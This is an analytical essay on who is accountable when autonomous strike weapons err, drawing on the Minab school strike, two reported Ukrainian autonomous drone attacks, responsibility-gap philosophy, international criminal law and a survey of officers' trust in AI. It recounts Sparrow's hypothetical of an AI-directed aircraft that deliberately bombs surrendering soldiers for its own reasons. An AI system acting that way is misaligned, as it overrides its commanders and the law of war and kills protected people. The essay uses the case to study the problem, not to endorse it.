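# Accountability gaps in autonomous strike weapons and the precision officers demand

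## Who answers for a strike

Accountability for a military strike means that an identifiable person must explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, and can be penalized if the explanation falls short. Armed forces can usually find such a person because each of the many people involved in an attack has a job, duties and a superior. An autonomous weapon system takes over part of their work, since once activated it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, philosophers, diplomats and officers have argued for more than a decade over who is accountable when such a weapon hits something it should not have. Their arguments are hard to follow without knowing how a strike ordinarily happens, with people making the decisions.

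### How people decide on a strike

The latest public edition of the US military's targeting manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not released it. Bloomberg's reporters have seen the revision, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2018 manual divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives and priorities, staff develop and rank possible targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Planned targets go through all six phases. Targets that turn up during the fighting go through a faster version, in which a single aircraft may do nearly every step.

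One recent strike went wrong at several of these steps. On February 28, 2026, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) relies largely on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The missiles flew to coordinates that people had prepared, and nobody has suggested that a weapon picked the school by itself. Minab is therefore a fair test of how well the ordinary arrangements identify who should answer for a strike.

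Analysts record information about a site in databases that targeting staff later use. The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that builders had walled it off by 2017 and that it had a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, where the site kept its old label. An investigator can question the people who maintained that entry and their superiors. Under US military law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they fail to perform a duty they knew of or should have known of. Civilian analysts answer mainly to the agency that employs them, which can discipline or dismiss them. But the 2019 analyst did log the changes, and it is much harder to say whose duty it was to make sure they reached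 the main database.

The commanders of the air, land and naval forces under a joint commander nominate targets, as do the joint commander's own intelligence and operations staffs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect each nomination to explain how the target is linked to the effect the commander wants, so an investigator should have a record to read and an office to question. At US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, much of this work went through Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 streams of data. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

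Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information, officials told the Los Angeles Times, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality. A contractor is accountable to the government mainly through its contract, and on Palantir's reading, its contract did not include the check that some users were counting on.

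**Legal and civilian-harm advice.** International humanitarian law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. It also forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews target selections against these rules and may have to explain bad advice, but the decision belongs to the commander. Other specialists estimate likely civilian casualties, and if the estimate exceeds a set limit, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

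Until recently, a civilian-harm team would also have routinely looked at a site like the one in Minab, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of those teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the school. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error, but the explanation for its absence has to come from senior officials, well above the people who handled the target.

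Responsibility is plainest at the approval stage, when the joint commander receives a ranked draft list and can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. The passages NDTV published from the unreleased 2026 manual make commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Under what lawyers call command responsibility, commanders may also be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. They answer to the defense secretary and the president, and can face a court-martial. Congress can also question them, and in May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told its members that he was committed to transparency about Minab.

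After a strike is approved, units receive their orders, plan the mission and launch the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the people launching it to keep checking the target's identification up to and during the attack, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. A crew can therefore answer for ignoring an order, or for firing when the mistake was plain. How much this duty matters depends on what the crew can see. Sailors who launch a cruise missile at distant coordinates have very little information that could reveal a school there.

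After a strike, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance, the harm to civilians and whether another attack is needed. Finding fault takes a separate investigation, and not every investigation is meant to find it. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026, the Army examined the facts and circumstances of the attack, an official told the Associated Press. In the same report, WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, the official said an inquiry into wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. The investigators recommended no discipline.

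Investigators of the Minab strike interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July lawmakers were pressing for the results, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In late September the Pentagon still had not published its report, though officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. That account is plausible, but it also makes it harder to decide whom to punish, since each person in the chain can point to the next. A comparison with autonomous weapons should therefore assume that a human chain of decisions reliably provides people to question,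 but not always someone who is punished for a mistake.

### What accountability is, and what it is not

Accountability requires a person who did something or was in charge of it, someone else with the standing to demand an explanation, and a possible penalty. A superior officer, a court or a legislature may demand the explanation, but their powers differ. Congress, for example, can summon an admiral but cannot court-martial one. Penalties range from a reprimand to loss of command to prison. People often use "accountability" for three other ideas as well, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons comes from shifting between these meanings.

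Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves blame. It depends on what the person knew or should have found out, and on how much control they had. A planner who skipped a check out of laziness is to blame even if no one ever finds out. A person can also be accountable without being morally responsible. A ship's captain may have to explain an error that a sailor made while the captain slept, and may lose command over it, though many people would hesitate to call the captain a bad person.

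Criminal liability is narrower, because a court must find that a particular person committed a particular offense in the required state of mind. In *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab attack, Human Rights Watch explained that a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime when an individual commits it deliberately or recklessly. An honest error, even a terrible one, normally falls short of that standard. The organization refused to call the attack a "blameless mistake" but left investigators to establish whether anyone had been reckless.

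Service members can be held accountable for a mistaken strike, and even lose their careers, without being criminally liable. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The following April, Central Command announced penalties for 16 service members, including reprimands and removal from command, but no criminal charges. Its investigators had concluded that the people involved did not know they were attacking a hospital. Many critics thought the penalties far too lenient.

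State liability falls on the government, not on any individual. A government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute, as Human Rights Watch noted. Reparation does not have to wait for a conviction. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and said the failure to verify the target went "beyond negligence". The report is not binding, but it could help a later case in an international court, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

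A state is liable for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon and owes reparation just as it would if a pilot had dropped the bomb. People who worry that nobody will answer for such weapons mostly mean that no individual will. They and their opponents disagree about whether state compensation is an adequate substitute. The answer depends on whether one thinks accountability is for compensating victims, punishing the guilty, or giving the next officer a reason to check before striking.

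### The weapon and the loop

The US Defense Department sets its policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current version, as DefenseScoop (2023) reproduced it, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 text had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision drops the word "human".

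The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is, as the US Congressional Research Service has stressed. A fairly simple device can therefore qualify, while a drone full of artificial intelligence may not. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews has explained, whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander who approved the Minab list approved a particular building, although it was wrongly described. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon approves a kind of target within an area and a period of time, and the weapon's sensors and software determine the specific target and the time and place of the strike.

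Officers and scholars usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions.

- A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each attack. The Altius drone from the American company Anduril can find and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive an operator makes the final call to engage or abort.
- A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on warships, in its automatic mode, detects and shoots at incoming missiles under a crew's supervision. The attack may be over in seconds, so the power to stop it can be slight.
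- A human is *out of the loop* when nobody has a part once the weapon is activated. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys the ones it detects.

The Altius and Harpy examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which compares the loop terms with the Pentagon's categories. The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. Under the directive, a supervised weapon like Phalanx is autonomous because it needs no further input to fire, whereas the Congressional Research Service treats "human out of the loop" as another name for the whole category of autonomous weapons. Separating supervised from unsupervised weapons is more useful for questions of blame, because a supervisor who could have stopped an attack is one more person to question about it.

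Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on how engineers built it. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Users have kept a person in the loop by design and by procedure. A change of procedure could take that person out of the loop with little change to the drone, but it would greatly change who decides what.

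For now, many systems that headlines call AI weapons leave the attack decision to a person. Some are not weapons. Maven, for example, sorts information and helps build target lists, and people approve the strikes. Others use AI for only part of an attack. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Just Security says the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact without a pilot, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June 2026 that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

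US policy does not require the military to keep a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) set out to correct that belief. Reports from the war in Ukraine already describe drones that attack with no operator involved.

When an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target, an investigator can still question the commander who ordered its use, the officials who approved its purchase and the engineers who tested it, but none of them chose the target. One respondent in a 2023 survey of officers at US war colleges asked for precision above 95 percent. It is unclear whether that would be enough if none of these people can fairly be held responsible for the choice of target.

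## How accountability is lost when a weapon selects its own target

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about blame for autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, mostly using invented cases. In the summer of 2026, journalists reported two real cases from the war in Ukraine, one in which soldiers were killed and one in which civilians were killed. The evidence for both is weaker than the headlines suggested, and the details matter in deciding who should be held accountable.

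### Two attacks in Ukraine

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine wounded, and the toll later rose to three dead, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

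The date, place and deaths are well established, but the claim that the drone was picking its own target is a careful inference. It comes from a New York Times investigation published on August 24, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of the drone and of other Molniya drones that had struck the city. The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its data was not encrypted. Experts who read the data reported terrain images, which would keep the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of object its makers had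 trained it to attack.

From this they reconstructed the attack. Someone programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software was supposed to pick out the final target, probably a propane tank. But the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and blew up there.

The evidence calls for caution. It comes from one side in the war, and the Times published photographs of computers from two other drones but none of the fatal drone's wreckage. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. She has also cautioned that Russian technology of this kind is not autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο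 μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. In this case, a person seems to have chosen the gas station.

The other case rests only on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. On June 10, 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that Kokhanovskyy had described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no communications link and no video. *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, by Niles, quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." After the test, the company sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

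Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). His account is plausible, but nobody saw the soldiers die, and something else on that front could have killed them.

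If both accounts are right, the Bakhmut drones had far more freedom than the one in Zaporizhzhia. At Bakhmut a person chose a stretch of the front and software picked out whoever was in it, while at Zaporizhzhia a person chose the gas station and software only had to find something there to hit. But the Bakhmut test may have involved no wrong, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The more autonomous attack is therefore harder to object to, so neither attack works well as a textbook case.

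### Why control matters for blame

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias (2004). *The responsibility gap* starts from the everyday principle that it is fair to blame people only for what they control, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

The principle works well with ordinary machines. A manual, written or unwritten, describes how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves that way, the operator could foresee the result and is responsible for it, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. People who burn down their own house with a candle are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

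Matthias thought that machines able to learn would upset this arrangement. He imagined office elevators that learn from the building's traffic and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators had been changing their own settings since they went into service, and the operator did not choose it. Such a system learns by trial and error and needs mistakes to improve, so they are not even a defect. Neither party therefore has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, and concluded that there would be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. He also denied, in a footnote, that a high success rate would settle the question.

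The argument fits current weapons only loosely. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, pointed out in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that neither Ukrainian attack involved software that was adapting to battlefield data. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. Developers can test such a system on known scenarios before anyone uses it and tell commanders roughly how often it fails, though not when. Matthias himself allowed that a maker could be responsible for selling a risky elevator without a proper warning. But Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argued that gaps can arise even with systems that do not learn, because some of the causes are organizational and legal.

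The philosopher Robert Sparrow used this problem to argue against using the weapons. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks readers to imagine an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

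1. A just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular. Sparrow thought that an army owed this to its enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers cannot answer for the bombing. They may have warned the buyers that the machine could choose wrongly, and in any case an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
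3. The commanding officer cannot answer for it either, because the order to deploy the machine did not determine what it attacked.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and nobody can seriously imagine a machine suffering in the way that counts.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Much depends on the third step. Sparrow agreed that an officer stays responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, such as long-range artillery. Some shells land in the wrong place, and whoever orders the fire accepts that risk. He put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in the same class, but thought the comparison would fail once a machine truly chose its own targets. He compared such a machine to a child soldier instead. Children can decide whom to shoot, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children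 do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

The child soldier example can also be used against Sparrow. Enlisting children under 15 is itself a war crime, so the law already punishes the adults responsible, whatever the child then does. Sparrow could reply that they are blamed for recruiting the child, not for any particular killing. This is a good reply, and much of the later dispute is about whether the difference matters.

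By Sparrow's own test, the Zaporizhzhia drone belongs with artillery because it was trained to match a shape in a camera image and had no reasons of its own for attacking anything. If there is an accountability gap in that case, it has to come from the law.

### Five candidates in the Zaporizhzhia case

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is the best-known legal version of the argument. It concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban on the weapons and published the report just before a UN meeting about them, so it is best read as advocacy. The Zaporizhzhia strike can be used to check the argument for each party that might be liable.

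The operators are the crew who set the drone's course and launched it. To convict one of them of a war crime at the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. Under article 30 of the court's statute, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Other courts have accepted less, including the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That is closer to the standard Human Rights Watch applied to the Minab strike. Even recklessness requires that someone saw the danger and went ahead.

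When software picks the target, the crew usually knows less about whom or what the weapon will hit. They may know what kind of object the drone is looking for, and roughly where, but not which one it will hit or who is standing beside it. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), writing about Zaporizhzhia, asked, "Who intended those deaths?" He argued that the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. He thought it unlikely that anyone would prosecute a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it.

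That is a fair description of the general problem, but Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of it. If the reconstruction is right, the crew sent the drone to a particular gas station. A gas station is a civilian object unless it is making an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. A prosecutor would therefore start with the crew's decision and ask what they believed about the gas station. If army vehicles filled up there, the crew might say they took it for a military target, and the question would become whether the likely civilian deaths were excessive. Either way, anyone who sends explosives toward the propane tanks of a working gas station in a city can expect to kill people. It makes little difference that the drone hit a building first, since a pilot flying by remote control could have clipped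 the same building.

Commanders are responsible for the crimes they order, and here too prosecutors must prove what the commander meant and knew. Prosecutors can also use command responsibility. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, they must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known of it, and that the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures against it.

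An autonomous weapon resembles a subordinate in some ways, since a commander sends it on missions and can stop using it if it performs badly, but the commander cannot punish it. Software that attacks a bus full of civilians also has no intent, so legally there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Human Rights Watch raised both objections and added that a commander would often have no warning of a particular unlawful attack, and no way to stop it if the radio link was down or the weapon acted too quickly.

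One way around this does not treat the machine as a soldier. Devitt (2022), a researcher on human-AI teams, describes a proposal by another scholar, Miller, to define meaningful human control as the control commanders need to meet their existing duty to prevent violations. Commanders would have to understand a weapon's limits and restrict where and for how long it operates. On this view, an officer who cannot do that should not launch the weapon and is at fault if they do.

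Prosecutors would not need any of this for Zaporizhzhia, because the crew are human subordinates. The regional governor said Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since that morning, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone above the crew had chosen gas stations as a class of target. Charges over a whole class of civilian objects have a precedent, since the International Criminal Court issued warrants in 2024 for four senior Russian officials and officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, the officers in charge had about two months to learn what the drones tended to do in a city.

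Programmers are further from the attack. Devitt's conditions for moral blame are that people know the situation, can intervene and are free to decide, and someone who finished writing code months earlier could not intervene. To convict a helper of complicity, International Criminal Court prosecutors must generally show that the help was for the purpose of facilitating the crime. But if the Ukrainian experts read the code of the Zaporizhzhia drone correctly, somebody decided that the software should look for propane tanks and knew what kind of thing it would attack. The programmers could still answer that armies store propane too, and that they did not know the crew would send the drone to a gas station. The drone's failure to get around a building looks like bad engineering, which may be negligent but is not a war crime.

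The obstacles to holding manufacturers accountable are mostly in civil law. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so victims would have to sue the company. *Mind the Gap* argued that such suits would nearly always fail in the United States, because the law gives the military and its contractors broad immunity and because a defect in so complex a weapon would be very hard to prove. A Ukrainian family suing a Russian drone maker in a Russian court would presumably be even less likely to win.

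Nvidia's position is different, because it made a general-purpose part. The company told the Times that resellers, not Nvidia, sell the computers in Russia, and that it cannot track each device. Courts rarely blame the maker of an ordinary component for what a distant buyer does with it. But Russian military use of its computers should no longer surprise Nvidia. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build the weapon systems to be liable, and complained that the latest draft text at the UN talks placed no responsibility on them.

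Software makes the least difference to the responsibility of the last candidate, the Russian state. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A claimant need not prove that any particular soldier meant harm, unless the rule at issue depends on intent. Launching the drone was an act of the Russian armed forces, regardless of what the software did next.

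Getting Russia to pay is difficult. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 where Ukrainians can record their losses from the invasion, but Russia takes no part in it. *Mind the Gap* calls for personal accountability, which even full payment would not provide. Without it, according to a statement quoted in Harvard Law School's announcement of the report, there is "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims".

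The Zaporizhzhia case has two plausible defendants, a crew member and a commander. The main obstacle is that nobody outside Russia seems to know who they are. Ukrainian authorities opened a war crimes case after the attack, according to IRTAFAX. The software has made their job harder mainly by removing the radio signals that might have led them to a launch site.

A small change to the facts would produce a real gap. Suppose the crew had sent the same drone to an army fuel depot, a lawful target, and the software had instead selected the tanks of a gas station across the road. The crew meant no harm to civilians. The programmers had warned in writing that the drone made occasional mistakes in testing, and the commander had judged the risk acceptable and kept the drone away from crowded areas. Three people would still be dead, and a prosecutor would probably have nobody to charge.

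Blame would be easier to place in the Bakhmut test. If one of the drones had killed a farmer or a surrendering soldier, whoever launched them could not have claimed to be surprised, because on Kokhanovskyy's account everyone involved knew the drones would kill whatever they found. That is close to what article 30 means by knowing that something will happen in the ordinary course of events. Ukraine also bans its drones from attacking people without a human decision at the final stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If that ban was already in force in 2024, a superior could have disciplined the officer responsible without proving a war crime. Criminal law therefore copes fairly well with an indiscriminate autonomous weapon, but much less well with one that is usually right, because a reasonable officer can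 defend the decision to use it.

### Whether the gap is real, or new

Many people think the accountability gap is exaggerated. The most common reply among military lawyers, which Michael Schmitt set out in 2013, is that whoever decides to deploy the weapon remains responsible for the result, including for the precautions taken beforehand. This is the artillery comparison again. The reply works well if the decision to deploy was careless, as it might be in a crowded city. It is less convincing in the fuel depot example, because the officer was careful and would have to answer for a choice that was reasonable when he made it.

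Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. They proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Sparrow had already objected that this kind of solution is unfair because it risks punishing officers for things they did not control.

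A general who agreed in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does could be held accountable without being morally responsible, just as a ship's captain can lose command over a sailor's mistake. Because the general would have known the terms, it would be fair to make the general explain the strike and resign. But courts require personal fault for serious crimes, and a signature in advance does not establish it, so the proposal would not give victims a convicted war criminal.

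Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, gave Sparrow a different answer. He argued that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, so it is a mistake to look for one person who carries all of it. Others have gone further and claimed that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, because so many contributed to the harm. They have a point, since an inquiry into the fuel depot example could question the crew, the commander, the testers and the official who approved the drone, and might well find that one of them had been careless. But if they all did a decent job, their combined blame is still very small.

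*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. That position is stronger than it may sound for the weapons armies use now. Sparrow's machine chose to kill prisoners for reasons of its own. If no existing weapon does this, then the people who design and launch these weapons are the only agents involved, and any moral blame belongs to them. The remaining problem is foreseeing harm, which is familiar from land mines and artillery.

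Part of the legal gap also exists when people choose the target. At Minab there were people at every step, and it is still unclear whether any of them committed a crime. But investigators can ask a person who made a mistake what he saw, and sometimes they discover that he was reckless or lying. When software picks the target, they have nobody to interview about that choice and must look for fault in earlier decisions about design, testing and deployment.

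A 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin, Marta Bo and Laura Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined why those decisions are hard to sort out. Burak Oktenli summarizes its four main points in an article in Formosa Deportiva. Lawyers have not settled how the existing rules apply to these weapons. Unpredictable software aggravates older disputes about who is responsible when an attack goes wrong. So many people take part, from coders to commanders, that it is hard to assign responsibility to any one of them. Finally, when committing to use the weapon, a commander may be unable to foresee what it will do.

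Oktenli considers only the last of the four problems even partly an engineering one, so better hardware would leave most of the difficulty unsolved. Governments could address some of it by deciding, before a weapon enters service, who will be accountable for what.

Oktenli explains that drone swarms need special attention. Engineers decide in advance how the drones in a swarm combine their readings into an attack. If each drone attacks only when its own readings pass a set threshold, investigators can check the drones one by one. If the swarm follows a leader, they can question whoever set the leader's instructions. But some swarms are designed to succeed as long as enough drones get through, and then investigators can learn very little from a single drone's behavior about whether the attack was lawful.

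Investigators also need a record to work from. Gerald Mako, who wrote the longer of the two Small Wars Journal articles, expects autonomous weapons to leave little evidence, since without a data link there may be no operator logs or video. This would make violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Bakhmut fits his prediction, because the only accounts describe what the piloted drones found later. Zaporizhzhia only partly fits it. The investigators had no operator's signals to trace, but they had computers full of readable code and maps, which is more than a bomb fragment usually provides. The Russians could presumably encrypt such data in future weapons.

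Oktenli recommends that armies keep tamper-proof records of what a weapon's sensors detected, how confident the software was and when each step happened. These would help in a case like the fuel depot, where the dispute would be about whether the error was foreseeable. But the records would be only as reliable as the sensor data. If an enemy had spent weeks feeding the drones false signals, the log could be complete and consistent without showing that the target was not what it seemed.

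## The war college experiment and the 95 percent remark

An investigator looking into a wrong strike by an autonomous weapon would probably start with the officer who launched it. Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports an experiment on what leads such officers to trust military technology that uses AI. One respondent made the remark about precision above 95 percent.

Lushenko, then an Army lieutenant colonel, ran the survey in October 2023 at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The services send experienced officers to these colleges and later choose generals and admirals from among them. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to his January 2024 account for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Each rated nine scenarios, for a total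 of more than 800 ratings.

### What the officers saw

Every scenario began the same way. The officers were to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary, meaning a country of roughly equal military strength. Then came a description of the technology and its results, made up of nine features:

- the platform, which could be on the ground, in the air or in space
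- the purpose, either strikes or a non-lethal job such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications or protecting troops
- the precision, which could be moderate, substantial or maximum
- the degree of autonomy, which could be manual operation, control shared between human and machine (the study's term is "mixed-initiative") or full autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties, starting at 0–2
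- the number of American soldiers saved, also starting at 0–2
- the contribution to the mission, which could be low, medium or high
- the regulation, which could be none, American or international
- another country that had adopted the technology, from a list of China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel and Saudi Arabia

Software picked the value of each feature at random, so there were thousands of possible scenarios. After each scenario, the officer rated their trust in the technology from 1, for strong distrust, to 5, for strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so the neutral midpoint of 3 became .5. He defined trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

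To improve the quality of the answers, he registered the study in advance, included an attention check, and compared response times with limits of one and ten minutes. He also showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the main nine, and the two answers agreed 87 percent of the time. That is good for a survey of this type, though officers may have remembered their first answer. Ten minutes for nine scenarios with nine features each leaves about seven seconds per feature, so the ratings are quick impressions.

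### How a conjoint experiment works

The study is a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of a described case at once to measure each one's effect on the answer. Market researchers use the method to learn which product features buyers care about, and political scientists have used it widely since 2014. Many conjoint studies ask people to choose between two candidates or products shown side by side. The officers in Lushenko's study rated one technology at a time, but the analysis is much the same.

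Precision makes a good example. Take all the ratings of scenarios in which precision was at its maximum, whatever the other eight features were, and average them. The result is .70. An average of this kind is a marginal mean, and it measures how favorably people regard profiles with a given feature while ignoring everything else about them, as in the definition in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). The marginal mean for moderate precision is .59. The difference between the two is the average marginal component effect, usually shortened to AMCE:

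AMCE of maximum precision = .70 − .59 = .11

The subtraction is fair because the software assigned the features at random. The highly precise technologies included both strike weapons that killed many civilians and harmless radio relays, and the moderately precise ones had about the same mix. The other features therefore even out, leaving the effect of precision. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives the proof that under independent randomization this simple difference in averages equals the causal effect.

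An AMCE compares one level with a baseline that the researcher chooses. Lushenko's baselines included moderate precision, strikes, shared control, 0–2 civilian casualties and no regulation. If he had chosen maximum precision as the baseline, the same data would have given −.11 for moderate precision. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) recommended marginal means for describing how much people like something, because marginal means do not depend on the baseline. Lushenko reported both AMCEs and marginal means.

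His description of the AMCE can mislead. He wrote of changes in the "probability" of trust, which would be right if officers had chosen between two technologies, since the AMCE would then be the change in the chance of being chosen. But they gave ratings, so an effect of .11 means that the average rating rose by 11 percent of the length of the scale, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale, not that 11 more officers in every hundred came to trust the technology.

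### What raised and lowered trust

The results that bear most on autonomous weapons are these:

| Feature | Average trust | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate precision | .59 | | (baseline) |
| Substantial precision | .62 | +.03 | moderate precision |
| Maximum precision | .70 | +.11 | moderate precision |
| Shared control | .68 | | (baseline) |
| Full autonomy | .59 | −.09 | shared control |
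| Intelligence collection | .68 | +.07 | strikes |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | +.05 | medium contribution |
| International regulation | .67 | +.09 | no regulation |
| Highest civilian casualties | .47 | −.31 | 0–2 casualties |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. Going from the lowest level of casualties to the highest lowered trust by about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale. The average at the highest level is the only one Lushenko reported in the article that falls below the neutral midpoint. On average, the officers mildly trusted even fully autonomous technology, though many of the scenarios behind that average involved only benign uses, such as a communications relay.

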